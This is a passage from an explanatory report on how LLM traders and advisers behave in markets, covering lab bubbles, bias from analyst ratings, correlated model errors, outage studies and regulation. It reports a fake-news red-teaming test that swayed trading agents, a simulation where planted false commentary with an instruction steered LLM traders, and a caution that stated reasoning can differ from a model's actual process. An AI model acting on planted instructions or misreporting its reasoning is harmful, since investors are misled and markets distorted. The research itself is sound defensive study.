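The agents in *Machine Spirits* only made forecasts. *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) had LLMs buy and sell shares with limited cash. Each market had 20 traders run by one model, or 24 split between two models, and lasted 20 periods after three practice rounds. A share paid 0.4 or 1.0 units per period, cash earned 5 percent, and the experimenters bought back every share for 14 at the end. The instructions stated that the fundamental value was always 14.

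Averaged over all the models, prices still rose above 14 and then came back down. The gap between market price and fundamental value varied widely between models. Its typical size, calculated here as the square root of the average squared gap that Ouyang and Sui report, was about 10.7 for Llama 3.1 70B and 10.3 for GPT-4o Mini, but only 0.2 for Llama 3.3 70B and almost zero for DeepSeek V3. Newer versions usually had smaller gaps than older ones, though the gap for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 5.2, was slightly larger than the 4.3 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

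Those two Claude models also took Hansen and Lee's test, and neither traded with the crowd in the basic version. The same model can therefore ignore other people's trades in one market and help to misprice shares in another.

The traders' forecasts may explain this. When the price rose by 10 percent in one period, they raised their forecast of the return over the next ten periods by about 4 percentage points, although they knew the value was constant. They also acted on their forecasts, whereas surveys of human investors find only a weak link between what people expect and what they buy.

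Ouyang and Sui had another LLM score the traders' written reasons for 20 habits of thought, each from 0 to 1. When the price was above 14, the scores for following momentum and for buying an overpriced share to resell at a higher price were each about 0.2 higher than at other times. The score for herding rose by about 0.01 at most. These scores depend on the reasons the traders gave, and Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) caution in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* that an LLM's stated reasoning can differ from the process behind its trade.

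Changing the traders' instructions gives stronger evidence of cause, and Ouyang and Sui did this by encouraging or discouraging one habit at a time in every trader. They don't label the unit of their results, but it appears to be the average price.

| Habit | Encouraged | No instruction | Discouraged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Following momentum | 22.3 | 17.0 | 15.4 |
| Buying to resell at a higher price | 22.0 | 17.0 | 15.4 |
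| Extrapolating past prices | 20.2 | 17.0 | 14.7 |
| Herding | 17.1 | 17.0 | 16.5 |

Telling the traders to herd made almost no difference to overpricing, while telling them to follow momentum roughly tripled it. Discouraging extrapolation cut overpricing by about three-quarters. But every trader received the same instruction, and a single cautious trader among trend-followers might do no better than GPT-5 Mini did among the Qwen models.

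### Borrowing the analyst's opinion

People who ask a chatbot about a share often give it something to read. Hu and Zhao (2026), in *Fin-Bias*, gave 8,868 analysts' reports on individual companies to 19 LLMs and asked them to respond to each with a bullish, neutral or bearish rating of their own. The LLMs saw the original report, which opened with the analyst's rating, a version without that rating, and a version with a false rating in its place.

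| Model | Agrees with the analyst, rating removed | Agrees with the analyst, rating shown | Gives the false rating when shown it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 95% | 34% |
| GPT-4 | 90% | 96% | 49% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 80% | 91% | 36% |
| Mistral 7B | 79% | 96% | 60% |
| Gemma 7B | 88% | 98% | 11% |

Hu and Zhao put the average for false ratings at about 30 percent, but their figures for the 19 models average 38 percent. Both numbers overstate the influence of the false sentence, because a model might have chosen that rating anyway. When GPT-5 saw no rating, it disagreed with the analyst in about 13 percent of cases, so it would have given the false rating anyway in at most 13 percent. The false sentence must therefore have changed its answer in at least 21 percent of cases. By the same reasoning, Gemma 7B may not have been misled at all.

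Hu and Zhao call this herding, but the models were relying on an opinion, not copying trades. That can be reasonable when the opinion comes from someone who has studied the company. However, a careful reader would become suspicious if a report gave a company a bearish rating and then praised it for several pages.

The true ratings were also poor predictors of how the shares performed. Analysts were bullish in 72 percent of the reports and bearish in only 0.3 percent. Hu and Zhao compared the ratings with the shares' later performance, counting the top 30 percent as bullish, the bottom 30 percent as bearish and the rest as neutral. The analysts were right 33 percent of the time, less than the 40 percent they would have scored by always answering "neutral". The LLMs that saw their ratings did about as well as the analysts.

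Removing every sentence with strongly opinionated words improved most models a little. GPT-4 rose from 34 to 36 percent, and the best model reached 38 percent. No model beat always answering "neutral", so the test is better evidence of how easily opinions sway LLMs than of how much money that costs investors.

### Which test is closest to real advice?

Hansen and Lee's experiment is the clearest test of whether LLMs copy trades, but it is the least like a conversation with a financial chatbot. The LLMs received a private signal that was right 70 percent of the time and a list of who had bought and sold before them, and few chatbot customers provide either. A fund that gives an LLM its own unpublished research is closer to the experiment, and in that case the LLM's tendency to rely on private information could help keep prices informative.

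The two market experiments are more like autonomous trading, in which an LLM watches prices and places orders. Ren and colleagues report that some LLM agents already trade with real money. But both experiments make the fundamental value unusually easy to find, either by dividing 3 by 0.05 or by reading it in the instructions. Nobody can find the pump maker's fundamental value so easily. A model that stayed at 60 in the laboratory may have less basis for judging the price when a real share doubles, so these results could understate how often good models would chase prices. On the other hand, neither market had human traders or well-funded professional investors who could bet against a bubble.

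*Fin-Bias* is the closest to ordinary advice because the adviser receives a long document that mixes facts and opinions. AI financial advice is already common. Saxena and colleagues cite a Lloyds Banking Group survey in which 56 percent of British adults had used AI to help manage their money in the past year, and 37 percent of those users had asked it for investment research or recommendations. The weakness of *Fin-Bias* is that each model saw only one report, while a current chatbot can search for others and check them against the company's accounts.

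Trading agents that read the news show a similar weakness. Ren and colleagues describe a test called AutoRedTrader, which generated fake financial news and revised it based on how an agent reacted. Of the fake items, 69 percent entered the agent's decision-making and 27 percent changed the trade.

An LLM adviser could therefore pass on the crowd's view without copying its trades. If the pump maker's shares climb, analysts may become more bullish and forum users more excited. A chatbot that reads their comments would treat their enthusiasm as evidence about the company. Removing the analyst's rating would not be enough to prevent this, since GPT-5 reached the analyst's conclusion 87 percent of the time even without it. The adviser would also need evidence from other sources, such as the pump maker's order book.

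## What happens when many investors rely on similar models and sources?

Investors who use similar models or read the same sources can trade alike without watching one another. Prices adjust faster if the shared model or source is accurate, but if it is wrong, the investors' mistakes add up instead of cancelling out. Different LLMs clearly make many of the same errors in tests, but it is much less clear that these errors already move real markets. Most of the evidence on market effects comes from simulations, and data on how much money follows AI advice are poor.

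### Why extra advisers stop helping

Suppose an investor asks several advisers what the pump maker's shares are worth and averages their answers. Each answer equals the fundamental value plus a random error with variance σ². If the errors are independent, the average of N answers has an error variance of σ²/N, so she can get as close to that value as she likes by asking more advisers.

Now suppose that any two advisers' errors have a correlation of ρ, perhaps because the advisers read the same news. The variance of the summed errors then consists of N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

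σ²/N + (N − 1)ρσ²/N = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Asking more advisers shrinks (1 − ρ)σ²/N towards zero but leaves ρσ² unchanged. The table shows the typical error (standard deviation) of the advisers' average when each adviser is typically wrong by $10.

| Advisers | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.2 | Correlation of 0.77 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $10.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| 3 | $5.77 | $6.83 | $9.20 |
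| 10 | $3.16 | $5.29 | $8.91 |
| 100 | $1.00 | $4.56 | $8.79 |
| No limit | $0 | $4.47 | $8.77 |

With a correlation of 0.77, increasing the number of advisers from 3 to 100 improves the average by 41 cents. N advisers with correlation ρ are equivalent to N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, a number that never exceeds 1/ρ. That limit is 5 if the correlation is 0.2 and 1.3 if it is 0.77.

A share price combines many investors' estimates in a similar way. If a million investors each follow an LLM, and the LLMs' errors have a correlation of 0.77, the investors' combined estimate is hardly more accurate than one LLM's. Investors who do their own research can still correct the price if they have enough money.

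### How similar are LLMs' mistakes?

The 0.77 figure comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compares the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The correlation was 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude and about 0.75 for the other two pairs. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. By the formula above, the three models together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

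This comparison probably exaggerates how alike the models are, because even perfect forecasters share errors when nobody can foresee the outcome. If two forecasters correctly give an event a 60 percent chance and it doesn't happen, both miss by 60 points. The human figures also come from other studies, whose questions may have been more or less predictable.

Copies of a single model are even more alike. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) estimates that 1,000 agents running on the same model provide about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters. Mixing different models substantially reduced the correlation among agents. However, one of the question sets covered popular misconceptions, which may have led the agents to make the same mistakes more often than usual.

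The largest study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used multiple-choice questions to check how often two models that were both wrong had picked the same wrong answer. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, this happened 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if the models had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, it happened 42 percent of the time, compared with about 13 percent at random.

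Models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than random picking would predict, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as to LLMs. The answer key may also contain mistakes, and two good models will then agree on a correct answer that is marked wrong. This may partly explain why Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

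Models from the same company also shared more errors. The difference was 6.6 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2.2 on the smaller one. In a third test, in which 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, the difference was not statistically significant. An investor who switches to another company's model therefore gets somewhat different mistakes, but many of the old ones remain.

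There is less evidence on shares. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites a study in which eight LLMs' stock-price predictions tended to move together. For *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) collected live daily recommendations from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed shares, mostly technology companies, from February to November 2026. None of the models saw the others' recommendations. When all three recommended either buying or selling the same share, they all said "buy" 97 percent of the time in calm markets and 95.6 percent of the time after a fall in the market.

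The three models' errors had a correlation of 0.96, making the models equivalent to 1.03 independent advisers. Their majority vote correctly predicted the share's direction over the next month or so 59.9 percent of the time. Zhang calculates that the majority vote of three independent advisers with the same individual accuracy would have been right 64.9 percent of the time.

But any three advisers who nearly always say "buy" will be right and wrong together, whatever their reasons. Zhang's own recommendations were even more bullish, with 3 sells out of 833, so the optimism was not unique to AI. The figures also leave out "hold" recommendations. DeepSeek said "sell" in more than a quarter of its calls, and the three models almost never disagreed when all of them made a call, so at least one other model must usually have made no call when DeepSeek said "sell". The models therefore differed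 more than the correlation of 0.96 suggests, although an investor would rarely have found two that both said "sell".

### Do more capable models trade more alike?

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) directly tested how similarly LLMs trade. They gave seven LLMs 64 scenarios that varied a share's recent price trend, its volatility, analysts' views and the gap between its price and its fundamental value. They ran each scenario five times per model and averaged the orders.

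Any sensible trader buys when the price is below fundamental value, so agreement about that is harmless. To remove this agreement from the comparison, Ross and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicted each model's orders from the gap between price and value. They then took each of the 21 possible pairs of the seven models and measured how closely the parts of their orders that the line did not predict moved together.

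The correlation was higher when the two models were more capable, whether capability was measured by a test of knowledge and reasoning or by a ranking based on people's preferences between chatbots' answers. Capability and whether the models shared a provider together explained 58 percent of the variation in correlation across pairs using the first measure and 47.5 percent using the second. Sharing a provider made no statistically significant difference.

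The leftover part of a single model's orders had a variance of 0.021. Averaging over more models could not reduce this below 0.010, the ρσ² term in the formula. That implies a correlation of about 0.48 between models, so averaging even an unlimited number of them would reduce the variance only about as much as averaging two independent ones.

Ross and colleagues conclude that using more models from more companies does not address the main cause of correlated behaviour. Their evidence is weak. Each model appears in 6 of the 21 pairs, so one unusual model can affect more than a quarter of the data, and the usual significance tests treat the pairs as if they were independent. An appendix lists eight models, two from each of four companies. Any seven of those include only three same-company pairs, far too few to show that the company doesn't matter. Kim and colleagues had hundreds of models and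 did find that the company had an effect on both leaderboards.

Some models also rank differently depending on the capability measure. GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, scores second-lowest of the eight on the knowledge test but third-highest in the chatbot ranking.

Higher correlation doesn't necessarily mean higher risk either. Suppose a weaker model's leftover orders have a variance of 0.030 and a correlation of 0.3 with those of similar models, while a better model's have a variance of 0.010 and a correlation of 0.6. The floor, which is variance times correlation, is then 0.009 for the weaker models and 0.006 for the better ones. Better models may behave less randomly, which would raise the correlation and reduce the variance at the same time. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that the floor rises only if the increase in correlation outweighs the fall in variance. They estimated one floor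 for all the models together, so they didn't show that it rises with capability.

Some of the leftover orders may be reasonable responses to a trend or an analyst's opinion rather than mistakes. They could also look alike because a straight line fits all the models badly in the same way. For example, if every model caps its order size, the line will miss in the same direction for all of them when the gap is large.

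### When every trader reads the same false commentary

Ross and colleagues then simulated a market for one stock. Its fundamental value started at $100, jumped to $120 a third of the way through the 100 rounds and fell to $90 two-thirds of the way through. Some traders were LLMs and the rest bought and sold at random. The price rose when traders wanted to buy more shares than they wanted to sell, and fell when the reverse was true.

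The LLM traders received a slightly inaccurate estimate of the fundamental value. Tracking error, the average gap between the market price and fundamental value, fell as the number of LLM traders rose. With only LLM traders, it was about $1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet is the most capable of the three but traded most cautiously, so prices took longer to adjust. The traders' similarity helped in this case because they were all responding to good information.

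In another experiment, each LLM trader also read eight pieces of commentary every round. When the commentary was general and mixed, LLM traders still made prices more accurate than random traders did. But when all eight pieces claimed the estimate of fundamental value was 25 to 30 percent too high, adding LLM traders made prices less accurate. With only LLM traders, the tracking error was five to seven times as large as with only random traders.

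A trader who believed the false commentary would value a share worth $120 at about $92 to $96, and so would sell it at $100 instead of buying. With the mixed commentary, every order from the three models pushed the price towards fundamental value. With the false commentary, only 68 percent of Gemini's orders did, 54 percent of Haiku's and 42 percent of Sonnet's. Random traders make prices noisy without repeatedly pushing them in the same wrong direction.

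This clearly shows that a false source can turn traders who improve prices into traders who distort them. It is poor evidence of how often that would happen, because the commentary included an instruction to use the lower estimate as well as a false claim. Real news rarely comes with such instructions, and eight sources seldom repeat the same falsehood for 100 rounds without anyone contradicting them. Ross and colleagues also ran each combination only three times, compared with five in the first market. The market had only one share and no human investors who could profit by correcting the price.

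The experiment also doesn't test whether a variety of models would help. Each market used only one LLM, and any set of obedient models would have followed the same instruction.

### Different models, same source

Using a mixture of models can remove only the errors that come from the models. In their appendix, Ross and colleagues distinguish three causes of error: tendencies shared by copies of one model, circumstances shared by all traders, and factors specific to each trader.

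Suppose the error in each investor's estimate has a variance of 100, of which 40 comes from the model, 30 from a news feed that everyone reads and 30 from individual differences. Averaged over many investors, the individual errors cancel out. If everyone uses the same model, a variance of 70 remains. If investors divide equally among four models with unrelated errors, the models' contribution falls from 40 to 10, which leaves a total of 40. Adding more models can't reduce the total below 30, because everyone still reads the same feed. In practice the improvement would be smaller, since different models share some errors too.

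The main shared circumstance in the simulated market was ordinary. Traders started with the same cash and shares, so they reached their limits at about the same time. Investors with similar portfolios or loans could sell together for the same reason, even if their AI tools had nothing in common.

Even when investors use different models, one model family may place most of the orders if the others trade less often. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, simulated markets with 15 agents, five each from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. In one experiment, they announced layoffs at a company either as plain facts or with an explanation. The explanation raised the share of Mistral agents that traded from 14 to 75 percent. It also raised their share of all orders from 17.5 to 57 percent, although they were only a third of the agents. Across 30 runs,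 the balance of orders shifted from 54 more sells than buys to 55 more buys than sells.

The explanatory version also differed in length and tone, so Li and Bandyopadhyay ran a larger test that kept the facts the same and added one favourable and one unfavourable comment. Across six new company events, adding the comments moved an average of 21 percent of trades from one model family to another, and differently worded comments moved 14 percent. In three of the six events, which families gained depended on the wording. The comments consistently reduced net buying, perhaps because longer announcements made the agents more hesitant.

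The test shows that counting the models investors have installed can overstate the variety of opinion behind a price, since an announcement can lead one group to trade while the others hold. It does not show that prices became less accurate. All three models are also small and date from 2024 or earlier, and current models may be less sensitive to wording.

### When nobody knows whose opinion came from AI

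A shared AI signal also makes other people's decisions harder to interpret. Yiqun Wang's *AI in Information Cascades* (2026) adds such a signal to the information cascade model, in which investors decide one after another and see earlier choices but not the reasons for them. Some investors do their own research, while the others all receive the same AI signal. Nobody can tell which kind made a given choice.

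Suppose that half the investors use AI, and that the AI and each investor's own research are each right 70 percent of the time. Two purchases in a row might reflect two separate findings or the same AI answer twice. A sensible observer would therefore put the chance that the share is good at 79 percent, compared with 84.5 percent if the observer knew the two investors had worked independently. Because the purchases are weaker evidence, people rely more on their own research. But repeated AI answers also make long runs of identical choices more common, which encourages copying.

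The balance depends on the AI's accuracy. If it is less accurate than investors' own research, its users start to copy the crowd before anyone can work out what the AI's output was. Wrong cascades are then more common than they would be without AI if more than half of investors use it. When few investors use it, it may delay wrong cascades and so make them rarer, though this depends on what investors do when they are exactly undecided.

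With a very accurate AI, by contrast, an AI user whose signal contradicts the crowd will sooner or later go against it, and everyone can then infer the AI's answer. If investors' own research is right 70 percent of the time and the AI is right more than 84.5 percent of the time, everyone follows that answer from then on, so the crowd is wrong exactly when the AI is wrong. If the AI is right 90 percent of the time, 10 percent of cascades go the wrong way, compared with about 16 percent without AI. Investors do better on average, but the crowd no longer corrects the AI's errors.

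When an AI's accuracy is between 70 and 84.5 percent, improving it can make the crowd less accurate. In an example where one investor in ten uses AI, the risk of a wrong cascade jumps by 3 to 4 percentage points at two levels of AI accuracy. After each jump, the AI's accuracy has to rise by another 4 to 5 points before the risk falls back to its earlier level.

Wang's model leaves out prices that respond to trades, and such prices normally prevent cascades in heavily traded shares. So the model probably applies better to a private company's investors, who may see who else has invested at a fixed valuation, or to bank depositors who see others withdraw their money.

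### Rare failures and fast exits

Sharing a model can make many trading agents more likely to fail at once, even if the average number of failures stays the same. Suppose 100 agents each have a 1 percent chance of a serious failure on a given day. On average, one fails per day, whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, the chance that ten or more agents fail on the same day is less than one in ten million. If the agents fail only because of a fault in a model they all share, there is a 1 percent chance that all 100 fail at once.

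Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, develop this argument mathematically for AI agents that act on their own. They prove that if all the agents share a model, adding more agents cannot reduce expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, below a certain minimum. They also find that this minimum rises if agents defer to one another, and that agents that defer more under stress can begin to fail together even without a shared fault.

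They conclude that monitoring cannot remove this floor and that only preventive measures can, such as limiting dependence on one model. This conclusion rests partly on the assumption that nobody can intercept an irreversible action in time. That assumption may hold for a payment that settles at once, but an exchange can sometimes cancel obviously mistaken trades. The numbers in their examples are illustrative and do not estimate how likely a failure is.

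Wang and Saxena simulated a similar failure using behaviour measured in AI models. Three 2026 models each sold their whole position in a share after reading a fake headline, and each did the same after reading the forged Emulex press release from 2000. When 400 agents behaved this way in a simulated market, one fake headline caused a crash in every run. In another experiment with no false news, 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened a crash from 9.2 to 17.3 percent.

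The result depends on how large the agents are relative to the rest of the market. The agents also left traders little time to respond, because each sold everything in a single order and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle. A fund that spread its sales over a day would do less damage.

The economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann argue that AI could speed up financial crises. When a shock hits, each financial institution has to decide whether to stay in the market or get out. Those that stay help to steady prices, but if an institution expects the others to sell, it does best by selling first. Suppose ten funds want to sell shares in the pump maker and each sale lowers the price by 2 percent. The first fund gets $50 a share and the tenth gets about $41.70. In their view, AI systems can recognise this situation and act on it so quickly that a crisis which once took days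 or weeks might take minutes or hours. AI could therefore make small disturbances milder, because it helps institutions decide to stay, but make severe crises worse.

Share prices already react to news within seconds, so AI would probably do more to speed up decisions that still take people hours or days, such as moving a company's deposits or withdrawing a credit line. Faster decisions leave less time for a denial to arrive. During the Tencent rumour, a lender's AI system might have demanded cash when the shares were at their lowest instead of waiting for the recovery. Nobody has yet seen AI accelerate a crisis in this way, so the argument rests on the incentives.

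### How much money follows AI advice?

Surveys suggest that many people now ask AI about investing. Most retail investors surveyed by Betterment, a US company that sells automated investment services, said they used generative AI to inform financial decisions, according to Axios' *ChatGPT loves this bull market. Human investors are more cautious* (2025). *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) cites surveys from 2023 and 2024 that put the share at more than 40 percent. The consultancy Deloitte expected it to reach 78 percent by 2028.

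These numbers depend on what people were asked. In the Lloyds survey, most British adults had used AI to help manage their money, but only about a fifth had asked it for investment research or recommendations. Some of the surveys come from companies that sell investment services, whose customers may be keener on technology than other investors.

Even accurate surveys of users would not measure how much money people invest based on chatbots' advice. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a bond and then doesn't change her investments counts as a user, and so does someone who puts her savings into whatever it recommends. A person with $1,000 also counts as much as a person with $1 million.

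Retail trading fell 5.6 percent during the ChatGPT outages that He studied, which gives a rough idea of how many trades depend on the tool. AI probably influenced more trades than this, because some investors would have asked ChatGPT the evening before or switched to another chatbot. But the figure also includes trades by people who used ChatGPT only to understand the news and then made their own decisions. The outages happened in 2023 and 2024, and both the tools and their use have changed since.

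AI agents that place orders themselves are easier to count. Wang and Saxena report that Robinhood, a US brokerage popular with retail investors, had more than 150,000 accounts for such agents by September 2026. If each account held $10,000, they would hold more than $1.5 billion in total. That amount would hardly affect the prices of the largest US shares, but a small part of it could move a small company's share price.

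Professional funds have far more money and can borrow to invest more, so their use of AI probably matters more for financial stability. Adoption figures for funds are little help here too, since a fund may use an LLM to summarise filings but leave every trade to a person. To estimate the risk, researchers would need to know how much money funds trade on a model's answer, how quickly they act on it and how much of that money is borrowed.

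### Does correlated trading show up in live markets?

The outages also offer the most direct test so far of whether ChatGPT makes investors trade alike. If it does, shares should move together less during outages. He compared 2,340 US shares during each outage with the same shares at the same times of day on the previous five trading days.

Returns moved together less during outages. Within industries, the strongest common pattern explained 14.1 percent of the variation in five-minute returns during outages, compared with 20.8 percent at other times. Across the whole market, it explained 11.4 percent during outages and 17.0 percent at other times. Volatility also fell during outages, with the largest drop in the part common to the whole market.

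| Source of volatility | Change during outages |
| --- | --- |
| Individual companies | −12.1% |
| Industries | −20.6% |
| The whole market | −27.5% |

Investors moving together would not be a problem if they were responding correctly to the same news, but later price reversals suggest that they overreacted when selling. When ChatGPT was available, heavy retail selling predicted lower prices over the next few minutes but higher prices three to five days later. The reversal was weaker after outages. There was no similar pattern for retail buying.

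But he found no statistically significant change during outages in the clearest measure of herding, which is how evenly retail investors' orders were divided between buying and selling. If ChatGPT had been getting these investors to take the same side, their orders should have become more evenly divided without it. Instead, the balance fluctuated more from one interval to the next.

The effect on volatility also seems too large, since it is hard to see how a drop of less than 6 percent in retail trading could remove more than a quarter of market-wide volatility. There were only 21 outages, lasting about 100 minutes on average, so a few unusually calm afternoons could have produced much of the difference. Retail trading still fell when He excluded outages that coincided with major economic announcements, but many other things can calm a market.

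Other researchers compared trading before and after ChatGPT's release. UB School of Management's *When AI reads the fine print, markets begin to shift* describes a study of companies with detailed, complex filings, where an AI explanation is most useful. After the release, retail orders in their shares became more one-sided, but short-term volatility became steadier. Zhang cites another paper that found more one-sided trading in companies that are hard to understand. These results seem to conflict with He's, but the studies measure different things. An outage interrupts access for an hour or two, while a comparison over many months can capture lasting changes in habits, along with the effects of anything else that changed in 2023.

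More similar trading may also mean that retail investors are making fewer mistakes. WashU Olin reports that their trades have grown more similar to institutions' trades since ChatGPT appeared. Hirshleifer and colleagues found that AI-written articles on Seeking Alpha were associated with less disagreement among users and more informative retail trading. Hirshleifer also mentions a study of Italy's ChatGPT ban, in which investors' holdings became more correlated and their portfolios more volatile after they lost access. The tool may have helped them diversify.

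The outage studies find that access to the AI tool has some effect on trading. Wu Fan, a professor quoted by CUHK Business School, concludes instead that generative AI echoes existing market sentiment and does not independently influence trading. If that is true, AI answers and trades would move together even if the answers changed nobody's mind. The outage studies are better evidence on this point because they compare trading with and without the tool.

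The benefits may also arrive before the costs. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* estimates that price efficiency improved more at companies with greater exposure to ChatGPT, but the gains peaked about ten and a half months after its launch. That fits the paper's model, in which shared errors eventually outweigh the gains. This is only one estimate, however, and the gains could have faded for other reasons, such as the spread of rival tools.

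These studies all concern people who consult a chatbot, not agents that trade by themselves. In their November 2026 survey of research on trading agents, Ren and colleagues found no study that applies standard measures of herding to live agent trading. One such measure dates from 1992 and is simple to calculate. Suppose 100 agents trade the pump maker's shares in a week and 70 buy, while half of the agents' trades in all shares are purchases. The gap is 20 percentage points. Chance alone would produce an average gap of about 4 points, so the herding measure is about 16 points.

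Brokers that host thousands of agents already have the necessary order records. But a high score would not prove that a shared model was responsible, because agents might all buy after a good earnings report. Researchers would also have to know which model and sources each agent used, and compare agents that shared a model or a news feed with agents that did not.

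## Which safeguards are regulators using or considering?

Regulators have binding rules that prohibit forged filings and lies about shares, and that limit sudden price falls. Few of these rules mention AI, but most apply whether a person or an AI produced the content. For the risk that many investors will rely on the same models, regulators have mostly voluntary guidance, and they cannot yet measure that risk well.

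| Failure | Safeguard | Status in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False origin | Individual logins for people who file with the SEC | In force since 2025 |
| False origin | Digitally signed documents and images | Voluntary |
| Undisclosed AI content | EU marking and labelling duties | In force, with extra time for some older systems |
| False statements | Fraud and market manipulation law | In force |
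| Poor advice | Supervision of brokers and advisers | In force, with advisory guidance on AI |
| Poor advice | SEC rule on conflicts of interest in predictive software | Withdrawn in 2025 |
| Shared models | Financial Stability Board's 12 sound practices | Advisory |
| Shared models | UK oversight of critical suppliers | In force, but no supplier designated by April 2026 |
| Shared models | Audits of how alike AI systems trade | Proposed by researchers |
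| Rapid falls | Trading halts | In force |

### Checking who sent it

When the fake bid for Avon appeared in 2015, a username and password were enough to file on EDGAR, the SEC's database. The SEC has since replaced that login system with EDGAR Next, which became mandatory in September 2025. Everyone who files now has a personal account and confirms each login with a second step, such as a code sent to a phone. Each company appoints administrators, normally at least two, to decide who may file for it and to confirm the list once a year. A stolen password is therefore no longer enough to file, and the SEC can see which account submitted a document.

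This makes it harder to impersonate the pump maker, but it would not necessarily stop another fake bid. Genuine bidders must be able to file documents that appear on a target's page, so a forger could open an account for an invented firm and do the same. Applicants must send the SEC a notarised signature, but a notary verifies the signer's identity, not the bidder's finances. Fake filings were rare before the change, so it will be hard to tell whether EDGAR Next has reduced them.

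Digital signatures could protect press releases in a similar way. The pump maker would create two linked keys, keep one secret and publish the other. Its software would use the secret key to sign each release, and a news agency's software would check the signature with the public key. The check fails if anyone changes a single digit or signs with a different key. Mark Jakob's email would have failed this check in 2000 if Internet Wire had required Emulex's signature.

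For images and video, an industry group that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC has developed a voluntary standard called Content Credentials. It attaches a signed record of which camera or program made a file and how people later edited it. Anyone can remove the record by taking a screenshot, and most genuine photographs have never had one, so a missing record would be weak evidence about whether a picture of smoke near the Pentagon was real.

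Digital signatures would probably help most where software reads the news. A trading program can check a signature in a fraction of a second and ignore any headline that fails, while a person scrolling through social media is unlikely to check at all. But a valid signature shows only who published a statement, and a company can sign false financial accounts.

### Labelling AI content

The EU's AI Act goes furthest in requiring people to disclose synthetic content. Article 50 requires companies that supply AI generators to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial, except when the tool only helps with ordinary editing. People who use AI professionally must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Companies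 that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market until February 2027 to add the machine-readable marks. A provisional deal between the European Parliament and member states in May 2026 shortened the extension to 2 December 2026. The extension did not cover the duties of professional users.

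A voluntary code of practice is meant to explain how companies can comply. The first draft, from December 2025, recommended marking AI-generated content in several ways at once, because each mark is easy to lose. Information attached to a file is lost when someone copies the text elsewhere. A watermark hidden in the choice of words survives copying but may not survive a thorough rewrite.

Much financial writing falls outside the labelling duty. If a brokerage analyst uses an LLM to draft a note on the pump maker and a supervisor approves it, the brokerage need not tell readers. The duty also doesn't apply to someone who posts share tips as a private hobby, because they are not a professional user. A forger can also run a freely downloadable model without any watermark.

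Labels could even mislead readers if honest people use them and liars don't. Suppose that of 100 posts, people wrote 60 true ones, and AI wrote 30 true ones and 10 false ones. If only the honest AI users add labels, 70 posts have no label, and 14 percent of those are false, compared with 10 percent of all posts. Readers who trust unlabelled posts more would then be trusting the posts that are more likely to be false. Gordon Pennycook and other psychologists found a related effect in experiments published in 2020. When they put warnings on some false headlines, people became more likely to believe the false headlines that had no warning.

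Supporters of labelling can argue that the machine-readable mark does not depend on the user's honesty, because the generator adds it automatically. The mark could catch careless people such as Lu Runkai, who posted an app's article on the tax rumour in full. But China has required both visible labels and hidden marks of this kind since September 2025, and his article and several of the other Chinese rumours appeared after that. The requirement did not prevent them, although it may have prevented others that nobody knows about.

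The larger problem is that a label describes how a text was made, but investors need to know whether it is true. If most accurate research also carries an AI label, the label will do almost nothing to help them identify false texts.

### Punishing false statements

In the United States, the SEC's anti-fraud Rule 10b-5 bans false statements about important facts in connection with buying or selling securities, whether a person or a program wrote them. The SEC has to show that the accused knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. In 2019 the Supreme Court upheld a fraud finding against Francis Lorenzo, an investment banker who had emailed false claims to investors, even though his boss had supplied the wording. Someone who knowingly sends out an LLM's false article would have a similarly weak defence in saying that the LLM wrote it.

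The EU's Market Abuse Regulation is broader because it also covers people who spread misleading information they should have known was false. The Chinese regulator went further and fined people just for publishing information without checking it.

A stricter legal standard makes people more careful about what they forward, but also makes it riskier for them to pass on true warnings they cannot prove. If such a law had silenced the customers who posted about Silicon Valley Bank's problems in March 2023, other depositors would have known less about a bank that really was in trouble.

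Existing law also leaves two gaps. If a chatbot generates a false report of a takeover bid and thousands of its users buy the target company's shares, probably no one has committed securities fraud under US law, because nobody meant to deceive them. Bank deposits are generally not securities, so a rumour aimed at depositors may fall outside securities fraud rules unless it also concerns the bank's shares, though some US states make it a crime to spread false rumours about a bank's solvency.

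Punishment also comes too late to stop a price from moving. It can deter people who expect to be caught, but it does little against those who are abroad or well hidden, as the five-year Avon case suggests.

### Supervising advice and research

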